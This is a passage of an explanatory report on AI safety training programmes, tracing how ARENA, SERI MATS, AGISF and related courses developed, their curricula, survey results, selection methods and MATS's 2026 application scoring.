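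McDougall also described turning a research paper into exercises by first reproducing its main results, often in one intense weekend, and then splitting the code into parts that each test a single idea. Places where McDougall got stuck tend to become hints. One set of exercises follows a paper on how GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence to name next. The researchers replaced signals inside the network with signals from a different sentence to see which ones affected the answer. This technique has many variations, so students start with the simplest. Each section should end with something satisfying to look at, such as a graph or a language model's output, not just a passed test.

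### ARENA in 2023

The second round ran in London from 22 May to 30 June 2023. ARENA compared it to MLAB but made it six weeks long to allow more depth and project work. Participants worked from nine to five on weekdays, mostly in pairs at first. They spent five days on the basics, eight on transformers and interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on training large models, then did a project of their own.

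ARENA expected 15 to 25 participants, and 16 answered the final survey. All 16 agreed, 14 of them strongly, that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job. Twelve were more confident that they were a good fit for alignment work, three were neutral and one disagreed. ARENA had no before-and-after scores for this round, so these answers are only participants' impressions at the end. OpenAI had already hired one participant to work on evaluations, and another had reached the final round of interviews at DeepMind.

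The ratings fit Shlegeris's views about teaching quite well. The median score for how well structured the material was came to 9 out of 10 for transformers and interpretability, 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training large models. Some participants felt they had not learned enough about training large models or reinforcement learning from human feedback, because they had used ready-made libraries that hid the details. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to have people build more from scratch. They also thought the weaker chapters had suffered from being tested less on students, which may have mattered just as much.

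They also wanted to add more conceptual material. The 2023 reading groups had been poorly organised, so they planned to match readings to the code. For example, participants would read about reward misspecification, which AGISF covered in its second week, while programming reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### The two rounds in early and mid-2026

ARENA now lasts four or five weeks. The first week, on neural networks, is optional. The next three cover transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, which are tests of what a language model can do and how it behaves. The last week is for a project. Participants program in pairs most days, and an algorithm uses their daily feedback to match them with partners they work well with. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but no longer offers a stipend.

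For the round in January and February 2026, ARENA received about 370 applications and taught 29 people. For the one in May and June, ARENA received 571 and took 27, of whom 26 finished. Everyone who finished rated their own skills before and after, from 1 for a complete beginner to 10 for a complete expert. The averages were:

| Skill | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
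| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Building a DQN agent | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |

These are large gains, and participants very likely learned something from a month of full-time programming with expert help. But it is harder to tell how much from self-ratings, because people who know little about a subject often misjudge how little they know. ARENA tried to allow for this by asking participants afterwards whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most of the summer group thought so, though a fair number thought they had first rated themselves too low, which would exaggerate their progress.

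A test would measure what participants learned better than a survey does. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test and could give participants another at the end. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to grade projects on criteria such as originality, depth of understanding and code quality, but the 2026 reports still rely mostly on surveys.

The summer participants estimated that learning the four weeks of taught material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. They thought reinforcement learning would have taken 3.3 weeks, but evaluations only 1.3. They also found the exercises on evaluations less polished and had more trouble telling whether they were on the right track. This further supports the value of quick feedback, although evaluations may just be easier to learn alone. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, which an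 estimate of time saved does not really capture.

Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all had secured them before ARENA began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and two of those openings had come about through ARENA. In the winter round, four people were at that stage, one of them because of ARENA. At the end of each round, ARENA could identify only a few opportunities it had created, though longer follow-up might well show a bigger effect.

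### Now that AI writes much of the code

AI models now write a lot of research code, so it is unclear whether people should still spend weeks writing it by hand. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a research manager at MATS who had been both a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA proposed making its existing material an entry requirement. The first week of the new programme would include coding with AI tools, and the next four would be spent on short research projects. Researchers have to decide for themselves which experiments to run and how to set them up, whereas ARENA's exercises are small and come with tests that show whether the answer is right.

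James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, agreed that people who already knew the material might learn more from four weeks of research. But few people manage to work through the material alone, and he pointed out that many programmes already offer research experience while relatively few teach these skills. That is a good reason to keep ARENA's exercises, though it is no argument against also teaching participants to work with AI tools.

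ARENA's content has changed more than its teaching methods. After the winter round, the program added a chapter of alignment exercises on topics such as how models become misaligned and how to interpret their reasoning. It also added material on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. These additions move ARENA somewhat away from Shlegeris's view that alignment can wait until after the engineering. During the week on evaluations, participants also build AI agents to test.

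Summer participants named coding with AI agents among the topics they most often asked ARENA to add, and its staff said they would consider the requests. When ARENA invited applications for its October and November 2026 round, the outline for the first week included advice on "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning", the same wording as in 2023.

There is still a good case for writing some of this code by hand, because someone who has worked out a gradient and checked it is more likely to notice when an AI model gets one wrong. But checking a large program written by an AI is a separate skill, and exercises that come with ready-made tests give people little practice at it.

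## How participants moved between programmes and into SERI MATS

People who had finished a reading course or a coding bootcamp had usually done little research of their own. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started SERI MATS in autumn 2021 to help them move from a reading group such as AGISF to part-time or full-time work on alignment. SERI planned to give each of them an experienced researcher as a mentor. At first the programme covered only alignment theory, which SERI loosely described as reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments.

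### The autumn 2021 trial

SERI found its first participants by asking AGISF's facilitators to name promising people. Many facilitators probably had someone in mind. When EA Cambridge surveyed them after the summer 2021 round, three quarters of those who replied thought that at least one member of their cohort was likely to spend their career on AI safety.

SERI interviewed the people the facilitators had named, then paid those it chose to work ten hours a week for six weeks. Participants went through a reading list by Evan Hubinger, who had led a cohort in AGISF's pilot and was the trial's only mentor. Each then wrote a clearer, longer version of an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post. SERI planned to publish 10 to 15 of these versions in December 2021. Hubinger used the versions to decide who would go on to two months of original research on a problem from a list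 he had drawn up.

This test took Hubinger little time, since he had only one piece of writing per person to judge. It was a good test of understanding, because explaining a difficult argument well requires understanding it, but a weaker test of whether someone would have good ideas of their own, which the next stage required.

### The summer 2022 programme

The second round took open applications. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) lists six mentors, including Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer the questions each one set.

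The programme had three stages:

- From 6 June to 1 July, participants read about one line of research and discussed it in cohorts, for about ten hours a week.
- From 4 to 15 July, each did a "research sprint" with a mentor to see whether they suited each other.
- From 25 July to 16 September, those who had done well worked on research full-time in Berkeley.

Participants received $6,000 for finishing the first two stages and another $16,000 at the end of the third. SERI also covered their expenses.

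SERI believed that people learned to do alignment theory best and fastest by working one-to-one with a mentor, and that for many people a reading curriculum alone was worse. It considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, so it preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. It also wanted mentors with very different approaches, because nobody knew which would work and it did not want them all to fail for the same reason.

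Later surveys support the point that mentors' time was scarce. In the winter 2023–24 round, 95% of mentors told MATS, as SERI MATS was by then called, that taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects. Money was scarce too. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour that winter, which let it take about 18 more people.

The evidence that mentoring works better than reading is weaker. MATS scholars rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10, and 38% said it was the most valuable part of the programme. But MATS chose its scholars carefully and paid them to do research for months, so they would probably have learned more than AGISF participants even without a mentor. A fair test would give similar people the same time and money, and assign mentors to only some of them.

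### The objection about late selection

A commenter on the 2022 announcement worried that the programme would put off cautious applicants, because participants would not know whether they had a place in Berkeley until mid-July, about ten days before the Berkeley stage began. An undergraduate who had turned down an internship to take part could lose most of the summer. The commenter suggested either running two or three shorter sprints with different mentors, so that one poor match would not end someone's chances, or guaranteeing paid work, such as writing summaries of safety research, for anyone without a mentor.

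This was a strong objection, particularly because SERI itself had listed low tolerance for risk among the barriers it hoped to remove. The $6,000 helped but did not replace a summer job. In their only comment under the post, the organisers announced a later application deadline. In the winter 2022 round, people were again chosen for Berkeley after six weeks of online training.

MATS came closer to a reply in its review of the winter 2023–24 round. It accepted that its difficult application process discouraged some promising people, but thought this was worth it because it expected a few exceptional scholars to account for most of its impact. This defends hard selection but does not explain why selection had to come late. By then, though, MATS had mostly solved the timing problem. Only applicants to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda still had to complete a month of training and a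 sprint before a final decision. Offers for the round starting in January 2027 were due in early to mid-November, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

### How the programmes were linked

Nomination by facilitators was the most direct link between AGISF and MATS, but MATS soon replaced it with an entry standard. From summer 2022, its ideal applicant had done technical research before, was strongly motivated to work on alignment, and understood alignment research as well as someone who had completed AGISF. Applicants could get that understanding elsewhere, and MATS encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every criterion.

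AGISF's organisers also pointed people towards the other programmes. EA Cambridge's report on summer 2021 listed the kinds of training the field still needed, giving MLAB as an example for ML skills and MATS for people ready to start technical projects. Participants had asked for introductions to mentors and more concrete project ideas, so there was some demand for further training. But MLAB and MATS had far fewer places than AGISF, and most people who followed the advice could not have got in.

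Several people worked on more than one programme. Thomas Woodside wrote the algorithm that scheduled AGISF's cohorts in 2021, then helped make Intro to ML Safety and managed MLSS. SERI (2022) listed Hubinger, Ngo and Hendrycks among 17 mentors for the winter 2022 round of MATS, so applicants could ask to work with Ngo, who had written AGISF's curriculum, or Hendrycks, who had made Intro to ML Safety. This overlap helped the programmes fit together, but it also meant that a small group influenced what newcomers read, how organisers trained them and who got to do research, so the group's mistakes could spread from one programme to the next.

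MLSS found staff through AGISF. Woodside looked for teaching assistants among his own contacts and on AGISF's Slack, where its participants kept in touch. He judged candidates on their teaching experience and their knowledge of ML and ML safety. Hiring good ones was much easier than he had expected. AGISF did not teach ML, but it had gathered people who already knew ML and were interested in safety.

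ARENA held its second round, in 2023, in a London building that MATS was also using, so that participants could discuss research with MATS scholars and see what the work was like. Participants who were about to join an AI Safety Hub research programme could ask to skip ARENA's final project week and take a break between the two.

ARENA later moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office for safety organisations. MATS also uses LISA for scholars who continue their research in London. In early 2026, ARENA's participants rated the value of being at LISA at 9.9 out of 10, and a MATS scholar gave one of the talks on reinforcement learning.

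### Whether to read or code first

In *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022), Gabriel Mukobi set out seven levels for people teaching themselves to be research engineers. The first was an introduction to AI safety, for which Mukobi suggested AGISF, Intro to ML Safety or one of two other sets of readings. The next four covered programming, ML, deep learning and transformers, where learners could use exercises from MLAB. In the last two, they were to reproduce at least five research papers and then run their own experiments. Mukobi estimated 100 to 200 hours for each level, or 700 to 1,400 in total.

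The reading is a good place to start because it takes a small part of those hours and lets people find out whether they accept the arguments about AI risk and whether they would prefer engineering, theory or policy. Mukobi did not expect anyone to finish with the reading before moving on, and wrote that the first level "kind of happens all the time".

AGISF suits this plan much better than Intro to ML Safety. The Center for AI Safety expected its students to know deep learning already, which Mukobi's readers reached only at the fourth level. A beginner taking Intro to ML Safety could have followed some of the lectures but would have struggled with the programming. Mukobi was not yet a research engineer and had drawn the guide mostly from other career guides and conversations with people in the field, so its order was not based on watching students try it.

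Buck Shlegeris had planned MLAB on nearly the opposite principle, that people could learn how ML systems work first and apply this to alignment later. Ngo's position was between the two. In October 2022 he published *Alignment 201 curriculum*, a nine-week sequel to AGISF for people who wanted to follow current research. It required AGISF's curriculum and courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning. Ngo still advised most people who intended to work on alignment to get significantly more ML experience before reading all of it, because he thought their own engineering or research projects should usually come first.

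Ngo and Mukobi both recommended starting with a short conceptual course and then doing a lot of ML. Ngo's advice was about when to return to theory. The sequel's later weeks covered subjects such as eliciting latent knowledge and agent foundations, and the course ended with a literature review or a research proposal. Ngo warned that researchers disagreed about which approaches were useful, so readers would have to form their own views. Most of these proposals are about deep learning systems, so someone who has trained models is better able to judge them. Woodside considered deep learning important even for conceptual research.

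The advice is less convincing for the most abstract work. A mentor in agent foundations on MATS's *Summer 2026* page described an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A person with both might reasonably study the theory straight away instead of spending a year on ML engineering.

### The gap after AGISF

A 2022 forum post, *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, recommended MATS for people who wanted to do conceptual research and MLAB for those who wanted to be engineers. But it said that the path from AGISF to useful work was poorly signposted, and that a shortage of mentors severely limited both programmes, so many capable people would have to learn more independently.

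The writer had not attended either programme and was relying on impressions. They guessed that learning in person with a mentor was best, then online with a mentor, then in person without one, then online without one, with studying alone far behind. They were less sure that mentors mattered for engineering, where a group of enthusiastic people might manage without one. They proposed that organisers use existing technical material to run more online courses in AGISF's style, and that local groups do the same in person.

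Local groups ran their own versions of MLAB, but the complaint has persisted. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* described a "massive gap" between BlueDot Impact's courses, which give no hands-on training in subjects such as reinforcement learning, and programmes like MATS, which expect participants to arrive with substantial technical skill. TARA was seeking funding to train another group of students, so it had an interest in making the gap look large. Still, ARENA says it is "not a true entry-level" programme, and it rejects most applicants.

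### How many people followed the route

The 2021 trial is the clearest case of people moving from one programme to another, since SERI recruited for it through AGISF's facilitators. It had roughly 10 to 15 participants, a small fraction of AGISF's intake that summer. At MLSS, a technical course, 29% of graduates had already completed AGISF or a similar reading group, but that figure does not separate AGISF from the other groups.

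MATS's later entry standard is much weaker evidence, because a programme can ask for knowledge equivalent to AGISF even if most of its scholars learned the subject by reading on their own or working in a lab. AGISF graduates who got into MATS might also have got in without taking the course.

MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 which AI safety courses and research programmes they had done, which would have given better figures if the application form had worked properly. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants who said they had taken a course saw the questions about research programmes, and those who said they had been in a research programme saw the questions about courses. The details are therefore unreliable for anyone who did not tick both.

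The number of kinds of involvement an applicant had ticked made almost no difference to whether a mentor ranked them for a place in MATS. If one ranked and one unranked applicant were picked at random, the ranked applicant would have ticked more kinds about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. This measure is crude, since one tick could mean a weekend workshop or a year of research, but it suggests that doing many programmes is a poor way to get into MATS.

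A question that asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order was more informative. MATS scored answers by how closely they matched its own order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Some of that difference may reflect conceptual preparation, but applicants also scored higher if they agreed with MATS. The scores were less useful for distinguishing between applicants who had reached the final stage.

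### MATS in 2026

MATS supported 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 and, according to its *Summer 2025*, 98 in summer 2025. For summer 2026 it planned for 120, whom it now calls fellows, with 100 mentors. It decided to run three rounds a year instead of two, and scheduled the first autumn round for 28 September to 4 December. Fellows in the next round will receive $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, along with housing, travel and a computing budget. Those with a strong project and their mentor's support can apply for a 6- to 12-month extension, which about 80% of applicants receive.

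By August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni, and 75% of those who had finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, though many would have been doing similar work anyway. At the start of the winter 2023–24 round, 37% of scholars said that without MATS they would most likely have spent those months on alignment research, usually without a mentor.

Getting in has become much harder. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. After a first screen, language models graded applicants. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research, MATS combined the grades like this:

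score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical grade was for ML engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, 0.85 if it was related and 0.60 if it was distant. If the grades run from 0 to 100, an applicant with a research grade of 80 would get 40 points towards the total if their experience was directly relevant but only 24 if it was distant. That 16-point difference is nearly as much as the 17.5 points available for ML engineering. The formula had no separate term for knowledge of the arguments about AI risk.

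Even careful scoring of applications predicts performance only roughly. MATS (2026) found that applications in three earlier rounds explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations. Scores on a general coding test helped predict who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them. Selection may partly hide the test's value, since most people with low scores never became scholars and so were never rated.

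The formal link to AGISF has weakened too. As late as summer 2025, MATS (2025) still wanted applicants to have knowledge equivalent to the alignment course that had grown out of AGISF, and expected those it accepted to take the course before starting if they hadn't already. Applicants no longer need to show this equivalence. MATS now says that prior AI safety experience is "not required", and it welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in ML. It still advises applicants to be familiar with the main accounts of AI risk before they apply. It recommends ARENA and ML for Good's bootcamp for technical skills, two other programmes for research experience, and BlueDot Impact's list of resources.

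MATS later moved away from its early focus on theory. In winter 2023–24, 52% of scholars' presentations included interpretability research, which MATS decided was too much. That winter it also stopped using Alignment 201 to prepare scholars and held discussions about AI safety strategy instead. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and its *Autumn 2026* page lists theory as one of seven tracks, alongside empirical research, forecasting, policy, security, biosecurity and founding new organisations.

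Of the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026, 107 had ticked the empirical track when they applied and 36 had ticked theory. Applicants could tick more than one track, and at least 17 of the 36 who ticked theory had also ticked empirical. Fellows can still work on agent foundations, or on mathematical explanations of neural networks at the Alignment Research Center. But Hubinger, who mentored the first scholars in theoretical work, and Shlegeris, who had designed MLAB, were among the researchers pitching projects to fellows in a large group devoted to experiments on language models.
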